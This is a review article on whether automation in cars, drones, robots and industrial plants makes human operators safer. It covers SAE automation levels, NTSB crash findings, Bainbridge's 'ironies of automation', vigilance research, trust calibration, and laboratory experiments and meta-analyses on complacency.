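# Does Automation Make Human Operators Safer? Evidence from Self-Driving Cars, Drones and Robots

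## What automation leaves for the human operator to do

Automation means that a machine, usually a computer, does work that a person used to do. It seldom removes the person. An airliner on autopilot still has two pilots, and a car that steers itself along the motorway still has a driver. But the person does less of the task by hand and spends more time watching the machine, ready to step in when it fails. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, have long debated how this change affects safety. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued, under the name "ironies of automation", that the machine removes some human errors but watching it may create others.

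The people who monitor automation have also changed. In *History and future of human-automation interaction*, Janssen, Donker and colleagues reviewed five decades of articles in one journal. They found a shift towards machines that move about in the physical world, tasks in which a late or wrong action can be disastrous, and users without professional training. The automated car combines all three. Airline pilots work under very different conditions. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) debate with each other how a car and its driver should divide the work. Abbink credits the success of cockpit automation to the selection, long training and pairing of pilots, to checklists and air traffic control, and to much larger time margins than drivers have.

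### Four jobs beside the machine

A driver whose car steers and controls its own speed may still be responsible for everything else. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) lists such a driver's duties as supervising the surroundings constantly, detecting hazards, and taking over when the automation fails. In practice the driver has to notice both the hazard and the fact that the car is not reacting to it, and the second can be hard. On the Ford model in that investigation, the adaptive cruise control does not slow for a stationary vehicle when the car is travelling above 65 mph. Ford chose this limit because the sensors can mistake signs and bridge supports for stopped cars, and needless braking endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual did not specifically mention the limit. To the driver,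 an undisclosed limit looks much like what engineers call a silent failure, meaning one that comes with no warning.

Drivers have little time to respond, but usually more than an instant. In 2024, one of these Fords struck a stopped car on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, where the road gave a clear view over the last 1,300 feet. At the Ford's speed of about 75 mph, covering that distance takes roughly 12 seconds, and any driver would need some of that time to recognize that the car ahead was stopped. During a five-second look at a screen, the car would travel about 550 feet.

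A safety driver sits in a test vehicle and corrects the mistakes of its unfinished software. Safety drivers have the same few seconds to react as any other driver, but they spend some of that time deciding whether the software is about to correct itself. The errors are also harder to anticipate, since one purpose of the test is to find them. Abbink argued in 2022 that cars under test could drive safely outside designated areas only because test drivers caught the failures. He noted that the major developers had to suspend operations during the COVID-19 outbreak, when their test drivers could not come to work.

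A remote drone pilot sees the scene through cameras and instruments, without the sound and motion that would alert a pilot on board to a problem, and has to notice a weakening radio link as well as obstacles and faults. Flying high gives the pilot more time to react, but delay on the link uses up some of it. For road vehicles, Assembly's *SAE revises levels of vehicle automation* reported that the engineering body SAE International introduced separate terms for remote driving and remote assistance in 2021. A remote driver operates the vehicle in real time and has the same few seconds to react as a driver on board, minus the delay. A remote assistant gives advice, for instance on whether a driverless taxi may pass a lorry that blocks its lane. The taxi can often stay stopped until the answer comes, so the assistant's main difficulty is understanding an unfamiliar scene quickly from a few camera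 views.

A worker beside a robot may never control it from moment to moment. The worker loads parts, clears jams or makes repairs within reach of a machine that can move with great force. Above all, the worker must notice what state the robot is in, because a robot that is standing still may be switched off or waiting for its next signal. If the robot moves, a person at arm's length can have less than a second to react, which is often too little, so factories use fences, presence sensors and limits on speed and force.

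### The levels of driving automation

Most research on cars uses a six-level scale published by SAE International. The examples in the table come from its one-page chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022). Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows down behind a slower vehicle. Lane centring steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane.

| Level | SAE's name | Everyday example | The person's part |
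|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Automatic emergency braking, blind spot warning | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Adaptive cruise control or lane centring | Drives, with help in steering or in speed |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Adaptive cruise control and lane centring together | Watches the road at all times and remains responsible |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Traffic jam chauffeur | May look away, but must take over when asked |
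| 4 | High driving automation | Local driverless taxi | Rides as a passenger |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The same taxi, everywhere and in all conditions | Rides as a passenger |

The main division is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2 the person is driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, while from Level 3 the car drives for as long as the feature is on. A Level 3 car may still require the person to take over, and designers have to allow time for this. De Winter and colleagues report that researchers typically discuss a range of 10 to 30 seconds. A Level 4 vehicle can operate without a driver within a defined area or set of conditions, and needs nobody to take over. When it cannot continue, it brings itself to a stable stop, known as a minimal risk condition.

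The full standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), assigns a level to the feature that is switched on at a given moment, so the same car can operate at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 0 in town. The levels describe the role that the designers assign to the person, whatever the person actually does. In SAE's example, a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on still has the role of driver "even while s/he is neglecting it". Much of the research on safety concerns the difference between the assigned role and the person's behaviour.

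SAE places automatic emergency braking at Level 0 and does not count it as driving automation, because it intervenes only briefly in a dangerous situation and leaves the driving to the person. Electronic stability control and lane keeping assistance, which nudges a drifting car back, fall outside the scale for the same reason. These are crash avoidance systems, and their difference from partial automation matters a great deal for the evidence. Emergency braking engages at the last moment, for example when a collision is less than 0.8 seconds away. As Abbink notes, no driver holds the accelerator down and trusts the brakes to prevent a crash. Partial automation works continuously, which gives the driver both the opportunity and a reason to stop paying attention.

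The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, reports that most drivers leave crash avoidance features on all the time but switch on partial automation only occasionally. Its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, has repeatedly found fewer insurance claims for cars with features that warn or intervene in an emergency, and fewer still with each added feature. The two bodies found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. A single figure for "cars with driver assistance" would mix these results, which is easy to do by accident because cars with partial automation normally have emergency braking too.

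### The vocabulary of failure

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A driver with good situation awareness sees that the front wheel of a parked car has turned, understands that the car may pull out, and prepares to brake. In a simulator, researchers can measure situation awareness by freezing the scene without warning and asking the person what was there.

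Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve a goal in conditions of uncertainty and vulnerability. Overtrust is believing a machine to be more capable than it is. Overreliance is depending on the machine more than its capability warrants, whatever one believes about it. The two often occur together, but a driver who knows that the car cannot detect every obstacle may still answer a message out of boredom, and correcting that driver's beliefs would change little. Operators can also rely on automation too little. Lee and See mention paper mills where some operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost part of their benefit.

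Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its failure rate and the stakes call for. Even a busy operator can be complacent. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, links complacency to situations in which other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. The definition implies a standard for how much checking is enough, which is often hard to set because nobody can check everything all the time.

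Skill loss is a decline in the ability to do a manual or mental task because a machine usually does it. People often say calculators have this effect on mental arithmetic. Unlike the problems the other terms describe, skill loss builds up over months or years and may remain after the machine is switched off, so even a fully attentive operator could take over badly.

### Three questions and their comparisons

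Whether automation makes operators safer can mean several things, including how well they respond to a failure and how many accidents happen overall. An operator who has been supervising a machine may respond worse when it fails than one who was doing the task by hand, even if person and machine together have fewer accidents than a person alone.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a driver working by hand mishandles one hazard in 1,000. With automation, the machine mishandles one in 10,000, and the driver, now inattentive, fails to rescue one in five of those cases. The driver fails far more often when needed, yet only one hazard in 50,000 ends in a crash. If the machine instead mishandles one hazard in 100, the same inattentive driver leaves one crash in every 500 hazards, twice as many as by hand. If the person alone mishandles a share *p* of hazards, the machine a share *m*, and the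 supervising person fails to rescue a share *q* of the machine's failures, automation reduces crashes only when *m* × *q* is smaller than *p*. This calculation leaves out hazards that the machine itself creates, such as by braking hard for no reason, and any change in how fast or how far people drive. It still shows that a system can have few accidents even when its operator takes over badly, so neither takeover performance nor the accident total is enough to judge the other.

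Who gets hurt in an accident depends partly on where the operator is. A robot that moves unexpectedly can injure the worker beside it, while a drone that falls can hurt people below but not a pilot many miles away. A car crash can hurt both the driver and others. In the two crashes that the NTSB investigated, three people in the stopped cars died and both Ford drivers had minor injuries. A system can therefore become safer for its operator without becoming safer for others, which a count of operators' injuries alone would not show.

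The answers also depend on what automation is compared with. Manual control is the obvious baseline for the operator's performance because it shows how well the same person would have handled the same event. For someone buying a new car, the realistic alternative to partial automation is manual driving with crash avoidance. If a study instead uses an older car without crash avoidance as the baseline, its estimate of the benefit of automated steering and cruise control will include crashes that emergency braking prevented. The comparison with no human operator matters most to a company or regulator deciding whether to keep a person in the vehicle. There is little reason to keep a supervisor who adds nothing in an emergency, but removing the supervisor helps only if the machine can get to safety on its own.

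### What each kind of evidence can measure

Theory gives reasons to expect a particular failure under particular conditions, but no estimate of how common it is. Experiments provide the strongest evidence of cause and effect. In a laboratory or simulator, researchers can randomly assign people to manual or automated control, stage the same failure for everyone, and time the response. They cannot reproduce real danger well, or a machine that works for months before it fails.

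Skill tests measure how well people perform by hand after using automation. To show that automation caused a decline, researchers would need one group to give it up for a long period while another kept using it. De Winter and colleagues observe that this is difficult to arrange. Cameras and sensors in ordinary cars can record where drivers look and what their hands do over long periods, but crashes are rare in these samples. Drivers also choose when to switch the automation on, often on the easiest roads.

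Crash and insurance statistics cover enough vehicles to measure harm directly, but they do not always show what the car was doing. Insurance records, for example, may show that a car has a feature but not whether it was in use. US manufacturers must report certain serious crashes if a Level 2 system was active within 30 seconds of the event, but the NTSB judged these data probably incomplete, partly because manufacturers do not always learn of a crash. Of the 35 reports that Ford filed between July 2021 and December 2025, 16 originated with the driver or the driver's representative. Accident investigators can reconstruct a single event almost second by second, including the driver's gaze and the state of the software if the vehicle recorded them. But because they start from an accident, they have no count of how often drivers caught the same failure.

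## Why theory predicts new kinds of failure

Much of the theory goes back to Bainbridge's short paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983). It is mainly about process plants, where operators keep an industrial process within safe limits, and takes some examples from aircraft. Operator errors had contributed to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Strauch recounts in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017) that managers, designers and regulators then called for human operators to be removed from such systems to eliminate human error. Bainbridge argued that the operators would still be there and that their job would be harder than before.

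### The tasks that remain

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which can be an arbitrary collection. Most of this work is monitoring the automatic system and, when it is not working, either taking over or calling someone more experienced. Automation also does not eliminate human error, because designers make mistakes that later cause problems for the operator.

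Taking over by hand requires physical skill, which fades without use. Bainbridge drew on studies of operators who had to move a process from one level of output to another. Experienced operators made the change smoothly with very few actions, while inexperienced operators made the output swing back and forth around the target. The sense of how strongly to act, and when, fades most. An expert who has spent a long time watching a machine may therefore handle the process like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from a clumsy correction. This is a bad time to lack skill, since operators usually have to take over because something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge did not have skill tests from automated plants to measure how much skill operators lose.

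Diagnosing a fault also depends on practice. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and Bainbridge argued that operators only develop a working knowledge of a process by acting on it and seeing the results. Operators taught only in a classroom would barely understand what they learned and would soon forget it. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, which later generations would lack. If so, a plant's safety record soon after automation could overstate how safe it would be once those staff retired.

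Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In that time they took in readings, made predictions and partly decided what to do next. Someone who takes over suddenly from a machine has had no preparation, and has to act on minimal information or spend time finding out more. A driver can take in a road scene much faster than an operator can take in a chemical plant, but may have only seconds to do it.

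### Watching for rare events

Bainbridge thought that people could not reliably do the other remaining job, monitoring, even though it sounds easier. Her main evidence came from wartime research. British airmen using radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more of them as a watch went on, although they were well trained and motivated. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025), the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why.

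Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and to report its occasional double steps. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent within half an hour, and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies. Many later experiments found the same pattern, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In most of them the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that in Mackworth's tests a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or prevent the decline, while urging people to pay attention had no effect.

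Bainbridge concluded that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" beyond about half an hour, so an alarm has to do it. The experiments support a weaker claim. Mackworth's observers still caught most of the signals they would have caught at the start. A machine's failure, such as a car drifting out of its lane, can also be more obvious than a double step on a dial, and people detect signals more easily when they are stronger or last longer. But observers in three of the classic experiments saw about 30 signals an hour, while a driver may wait months for the car to make a dangerous mistake. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect fewer signals when signals are rarer, so the laboratory figures may well overestimate how many failures the supervisor of a reliable machine would catch, though we can't tell from them by how much.

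Task complexity also affects performance, but not consistently. In one experiment, observers watched three displays at once, and their performance declined from the first signal. In others, observers monitored between 6 and 36 sources of signals, and their performance declined little or not at all over several hours, although they missed some signals throughout. Supervising a car or a plant is more varied than the task Mackworth's observers had, and it is unclear which of these experiments it more closely resembles.

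Psychologists still disagree about what causes the decline. Many use signal detection theory, which assumes that each event produces an impression of a certain strength. Real signals produce stronger impressions on average, but the two distributions overlap. An observer's sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the averages of the two distributions divided by their standard deviation. The observer reports a signal whenever the impression exceeds a threshold called the criterion. Detections can fall because sensitivity falls, which makes signals harder to tell from non-signals, or because the observer raises the criterion and stops reporting doubtful cases, which also reduces false alarms. In 1963, one pair of researchers who applied the theory to long watches found a stricter criterion, while another pair found a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate suggest that observers may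 instead stop attending for part of the time and report nothing during those stretches, which is hard to distinguish in the data from a mixture of the other two causes. The cause matters for people who supervise automation, because a driver who sees a problem but hesitates to act needs different help from one who is looking elsewhere.

### Checking a better machine

An alarm can monitor the system in a person's place, but someone still has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge doubted that operators would check a system that had worked acceptably for a long time. Making them write down readings regularly would not help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault. If a valve slowly sticks, the controller compensates, and the readings stay normal until it can no longer do so. The operator then discovers the problem late,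 when it is at its worst. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

A company usually installs a control system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly, which Bainbridge called an impossible task. When a computer weighs more variables than a person can, and does so faster, the person cannot verify each decision in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the company automated the decisions because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to say what the person should base that judgement on.

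This argument applies to some machines more than to others. A driver can see whether a car is in the middle of its lane without repeating the car's calculations. Checking whether the car has detected a stopped vehicle ahead is much harder, because the driver only finds out when the car brakes or fails to brake, and waiting to find out uses up the time the driver needs to respond.

Bainbridge's remedies depended on how much time a failure leaves the operator. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. If the operator has several minutes to work out what is happening, a manual shutdown is acceptable. If the failure develops somewhat faster, well-practised responses may give the operator more time. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, she thought only a reliable automatic response would be adequate. If engineers could not provide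 one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the process. She was thinking of nuclear reactors, but some failures of automated cars also leave only a few seconds to respond.

Bainbridge's remedy for fading skill was practice, either through a short period of manual control in each shift or in a simulator. Operators get practice on the job if a plant has frequent alarms, but if it rarely needs them to step in, all their practice has to come from training. The most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training. Training can't cover every fault, because unforeseen faults can't be simulated. Operators can learn general strategies for solving problems, but Bainbridge thought it inadequate to rely on written procedures alone for unfamiliar events.

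As an example of how much skill matters to people, she also mentioned a plant where operators switched the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were present. A monitoring job is boring but carries great responsibility, and it gives the person no chance to learn the skills that the responsibility requires.

### Relying too much and too little

The operators on that night shift relied on the automation less than their managers wanted. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley introduced a vocabulary that covers relying on automation too much as well as too little. *Use* is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting automation or using it too little. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the consequences for human performance,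 so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the machine. Abuse corresponds to Bainbridge's description of operators left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, and Parasuraman and Riley argued that it can encourage both misuse and disuse.

They named false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Designers often choose how sensitive to make an alarm without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose an alarm catches every real fault but also sounds in 1% of the hours without one. If a fault occurs in one hour out of 1,000, the alarm will sound falsely about ten times for every real fault, and an operator who ignores it will be right about ten times out of eleven. Engineers could make the alarm less sensitive to reduce false alarms, but it would then miss some real faults, which the operator would have to catch without help.

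Lee and See explain that trust influences how much people rely on a machine but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. They argue that safety depends on how well trust matches what the machine can do, which they call calibration. Overtrust may lead to misuse, while distrust, meaning trust that falls short of the machine's capability, may lead to disuse. They mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene.

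A person's trust can be about right on average but wrong in a particular situation. Trust has good resolution, in Lee and See's terms, when it distinguishes well between levels of capability. A driver's trust has poor resolution if it is almost the same on an empty motorway as in roadworks, where the car copes much worse. Lee and See also describe how specific trust is. For example, a driver may trust the speed control more than the steering, or trust both less when the sun is low. Someone who forms a single opinion of the car cannot make these adjustments.

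Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information on which people base their trust in a machine: its performance (its record so far), its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers built it for). The Ford model does not slow for stationary vehicles when it is travelling above a certain speed, but a driver could follow moving traffic for months and see it brake correctly every time. That record would justify trusting the car to brake for moving vehicles, but would provide no evidence about stationary ones. To learn of the limit before the first failure, the driver would need information about how the system works or what it is for.

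Trusting people are not necessarily bad supervisors of automation. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire measuring their potential for complacency detected 53.4% of automation failures, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine, and note that this needs more research. At the least, the result makes it hard to predict from someone's general attitude how well they will monitor automation.

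### When a more reliable machine is less safe

Bainbridge's argument implies that operators cope worse as machines improve, since they get less practice and have less reason to watch. Mica Endsley, who studies situation awareness, generalised this in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) as the automation conundrum: as a system gains automation and becomes more reliable and robust, its operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over when needed. A press release about the paper, *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), lists complacency, excessive trust and boredom among the causes, all of which get worse as the automation improves. Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, adds that automation can change the feedback operators get, and that people who only watch process information more passively than people who act. As a result,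 operators are slow to notice a problem and to understand it.

Worse takeovers don't necessarily mean more accidents, because a more reliable machine also fails less often. But a more reliable machine can still have more unhandled failures, as an invented example shows. System A fails once in 100 hours, and its operator, who is used to this, misses 1% of the failures. System B fails once in 1,000 hours, and its operator misses 20%. Over 10,000 hours, A fails 100 times and its operator misses one failure, while B fails 10 times and its operator misses two.

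| Invented system | Failures in 10,000 hours | Share missed by the operator | Unhandled failures in 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| B | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| B with a more attentive operator | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| C | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |

The break-even miss rate for B is 10%. Improving reliability makes the whole system worse only if the miss rate rises by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. Here the failure rate fell tenfold and the miss rate rose twentyfold.

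This cannot go on indefinitely, because an operator can miss at most all of the failures. System C fails once in 10,000 hours. If its operator misses half of the failures, C is still safer than A, and if the operator misses all of them, C is only as dangerous as A. Any machine more reliable than C is safer than A even with nobody watching. If the theory is right about operators, the danger is therefore greatest at intermediate levels of reliability, where failures are rare enough that the operator stops paying attention but still common enough that the operator is needed.

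According to Endsley's presentation, Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, reported 5,596 miles per disengagement in California in 2017. A disengagement is when the automated driving is switched off during a test. Human drivers in the United States had one crash per 491,641 miles. If every disengagement had marked a failure that would otherwise have ended in a crash, the test drivers would have had to catch about 99 out of 100 to match ordinary drivers. Many disengagements were probably harmless, so the real requirement was less strict. Even so, a car that can drive thousands of miles without help may still depend heavily on the person inside.

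The example with systems A, B and C assumes that all failures are equally serious and that operators do no harm when they intervene. In practice, an operator may take over from a machine that was working correctly and make things worse. More importantly, the miss rates are made up. If Endsley is right, B's operator will miss a larger share of failures than A's, but we can't tell from this whether that share is 2% or 20%. At 2%, B would be much safer than A.

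### Objections to the theory

A miss rate describes the operator like a machine part that works or fails with a certain probability. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, object to describing people this way throughout the field of human factors. They trace the habit to the psychologist Paul Fitts, who in 1951 proposed comparing people and machines function by function and giving each job to whichever does it better. In their view, the comparison always judged people by machine standards, so people's variability looked like a defect to be removed through training, procedures or automation. They argue that systems mostly work because people vary what they do and so make up for gaps in the design.

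In one of their examples, anaesthetic teams in heart surgery received a new system for monitoring patients on a heart-lung machine. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, the teams had to connect and label the sensors, set each to zero, and arrange the display in a particular way before every operation. They did this so regularly that they came to call the result the "normal" screen. Anyone who looked only at the equipment's performance would have credited the design with the results of the staff's setup work.

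Similarly, a count of the failures that an operator misses leaves out the problems that the operator stops before they become failures. If operators stop many such problems, the example with systems A and B understates their contribution, and an engineer who relies on it to restrict their role may make the system less safe. But the objection does not show how large that contribution is. The freedom that lets an anaesthetist rearrange a display also lets a driver answer messages, and Hollnagel and Dekker give cases but do not measure how often such variability helps and how often it harms.

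Hollnagel and Dekker also criticise what they call the substitution principle, the assumption that a machine can replace a person in one task and leave everything else unchanged. The assumption holds only where the parts of a system do not interact. Automated steering, for instance, may change where drivers look as well as what they do with their hands. They remark that Bainbridge did not address the principle explicitly, but her argument is consistent with their criticism. She wrote that allocating tasks by a list like Fitts's was no longer sufficient, because it ignored how person and computer work together.

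Another objection is that the theory predicts the direction of an effect but not its size. Bainbridge gave reasons why skill, knowledge and attention should decline, but did not estimate how much worse operators would perform when they took over. Parasuraman and Riley warned that trust, workload and risk interact, and that people differ so much that it is hard to predict when they will use automation. Later researchers ranked systems by level of automation and built models that predict operator performance from that level. In an exchange about the evidence for these models, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with David Kaber that the models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They wanted research to move from artificial tasks to problems in real operating environments. A meta-analysis of experiments on the degree of automation has since estimated some of the effects, though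 mostly from laboratory tasks.

Whether automation helps or hurts may depend on the situation. Bainbridge cited experiments in which people controlled a simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where they had much more to do. In another study, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was handling them. When the aircraft itself had an emergency, they reported planning more, and the researchers suggested that the autopilot had freed them to think about the problem.

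## Laboratory experiments on complacency and overtrust

Researchers can make a machine fail on a schedule and count how many of the failures people miss. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, did this with a flight simulation on a personal computer. Forty people took part in two experiments, working in half-hour sessions. The researchers presented the results as the first empirical evidence of what complacency does to performance.

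### A monitor that misses faults

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the main set-up in detail. Each of 24 adults had three jobs on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred in a window, pumped fuel between tanks to hold the main tanks at a set level, and watched four gauges for a pointer that had moved away from its normal position. An automatic monitor did most of the gauge-watching for them. When the monitor detected a fault, it lit a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, the failure was strictly silent. A green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had about ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

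Every ten-minute block contained 16 faults. In one group, the monitor's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for half the group and nine for the rest. In the other group, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Over time, both groups therefore had about the same number of faults to catch that the monitor had missed.

The groups' detection rates did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in all 11 that followed. After the fourth block, people with the changing monitor caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while detection in the constant group stayed low. The experimenters switched the monitor off for the last 20 minutes, and the constant group improved but still caught fewer faults. The researchers argued that people who use a machine that always behaves the same way form a fixed opinion of it early and stop revising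 it.

Within the constant group, the level of reliability made no significant difference. People whose monitor missed seven faults in every block did about as badly as people whose monitor missed two. This result does not support what Bainbridge and Endsley would predict, that people supervise a more reliable monitor less well. However, the experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real difference.

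The constant-reliability group tracked the target and managed the fuel no better than the others, so neglecting the gauges gave them no measurable benefit. The experimenters had told both groups to concentrate on those two tasks while also supervising the monitor. These instructions may partly explain why the constant-reliability group missed so much, but not why it missed more than the other group. When Parasuraman and colleagues gave people the gauges as their only task, detection was very good whether or not the monitor's reliability varied. This kind of complacency appears to occur only when people have other tasks to do.

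An erratic monitor is not necessarily safer than a steadily good one. The changing monitor caught an average of 23 out of 32 faults. If its user caught 80% of the other nine, the two together missed about 1.8 faults in 32. The steady monitor caught 14 out of 16, so its user would have needed to catch 55% of its misses to do equally well. At these rates, making the monitor less reliable to keep its user alert would reduce missed faults only if the steady monitor's user caught less than 55% of its misses.

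### The lumberjack claim

Other experiments have varied how much of the task the machine does. A hospital system, for example, might flag abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or give the drug through an automated pump. It can also have more or less authority at each stage. It might offer the doctor several options, act unless the doctor objects, or act without the doctor's input.

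In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation to test what they called the lumberjack effect. The hypothesis is that a higher degree of automation helps more when it works and hurts more when it fails, just as taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues give the example of a computer that helps surgeons find their way during an operation. If the hypothesis is right, a more automated version would make surgeons faster and more accurate when it works, but its errors would do more harm.

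Degree of automation has no natural unit, so the 2014 team only ranked the versions of a system within each experiment. All else being equal, one version counted as more automated than another if it had more authority at the same stage, worked at a later stage, or covered more stages. Manual work ranked zero. These rules cannot rank a system with a lot of authority at an early stage against one with little authority at a late stage, but none of the 18 experiments made that comparison.

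The team then ranked the results. If two versions differed significantly, the better one received a higher rank; otherwise they tied. For each experiment the team calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. It is +1 if the result rises with every step up in automation, −1 if it falls with every step up, and 0 if there is no tendency either way. The table gives the averages.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
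|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as operators rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages fit the lumberjack claim, including the one for workload, where a negative figure means people found the job easier. The individual experiments are less consistent. Of the nine that measured performance after a breakdown, five found that more automation made it worse, three found practically no effect, and one found an improvement. For situation awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect, and two found a gain. The team also counted some mistakes, such as following the machine's wrong advice, as signs of poor situation awareness, which makes it harder to use the measure to explain why people make such mistakes.

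Tau is based on ranks, so it doesn't measure the size of an effect. It could be −1 whether more automation made people one second slower to respond to a failure or made them miss the failure altogether. The meta-analysis therefore gives evidence that the effect exists in these tasks, but it can't provide the miss rates needed to tell whether a more automated system has more accidents or fewer.

The pattern was strongest in six experiments that compared systems that only inform people with systems that also choose what to do. In these, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. The 2014 team suggested that choosing their own actions keeps people aware of the situation. They recommended that people who may have to take over keep some part in deciding and acting. They also doubted the older advice that a medium degree of automation is best, because each increase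 seemed to have some drawback. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch, Manzey and a colleague ran both. Another laboratory needs to confirm the figure of −0.90 before designers rely on it.

### Professionals in a control room

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators in realistic simulators of industrial plants, pointed out in 2018 that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Those four show no common pattern. Airline pilots in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a complete cockpit, performed better with more automation. Air traffic controllers showed no effect on any measure. One group of military personnel did worse on the routine task as automation increased, and another showed no effect. Only the controller study tested trained professionals after the automation broke down. It did not support the lumberjack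 claim about such breakdowns, which is the half of the claim that matters most for safety.

Jamieson and Skraaning argued that the meta-analysis might help designers of simple systems whose users learn the job in a few hours. They thought complex plants differ in kind, because their parts interact in ways that nobody can predict by studying each one separately. They doubted that more detailed levels of automation would solve this. Several airlines had at first written fixed levels into their rules for pilots, but dropped them because pilots switch parts of the autopilot on and off in many combinations that can't be ranked on a single scale.

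In 2019 Jamieson and Skraaning published results from licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator. The crews tested a plant's pressure relief system using a computer that guided them through the procedures. They worked by hand and with three degrees of automation. During the test, a valve failed to close. Crews with more automation handled the failure no worse, and their situation awareness was better. The researchers concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

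Wickens and colleagues replied in 2020. Three of the four had worked on the meta-analysis, so they were defending their own model. Their most important objection was that the valve had failed while the computer guiding the crews kept working. Better guidance should help a crew deal with a broken valve, but the lumberjack claim concerns what happens when the guidance itself stops or is wrong. They also noted that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show the trade-off between routine performance and performance when automation fails.

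Another objection was to how the study measured situation awareness. Operators had to judge which readings were important in a given plant state. Someone can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open, which is what a crew dealing with a fault needs to know. Wickens and colleagues added that with eight crews in each condition, the study might have missed a real decline. When the operators rated how far automation had taken them out of the loop, their answers did follow the lumberjack pattern. Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings little weight because the crews' performance did not change. That seems reasonable, since people can misjudge their own performance, although the ratings were the measure closest to the question.

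The objection about the valve is convincing, so the nuclear study is poor evidence against the model. But the objection adds no evidence that the model holds for professionals, and Wickens and colleagues themselves called the model's relevance to real workplaces an open issue. Jamieson and Skraaning may also have classified the study's main result inconsistently. In their 2018 preview of what appears to be the same experiment, they listed it as routine performance, but in 2019 they treated it as performance during a failure.

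### What counts as a failure of automation

That uncertainty led to a wider discussion of how to classify automation failures. In 2023 Skraaning and Jamieson proposed three groups: a single component breaks, several automatic functions interact badly, or communication between the automation and the person breaks down. They put mistakes by people and organisations in a separate category. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) responded with a classification based on how the failure comes about. In their scheme, a machine can break down, or it can work as its designers intended in a situation they did not foresee. It can also coordinate badly with its operator, as when a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there and the driver has no quick way to override it. Several automatic systems can also interfere with one another.

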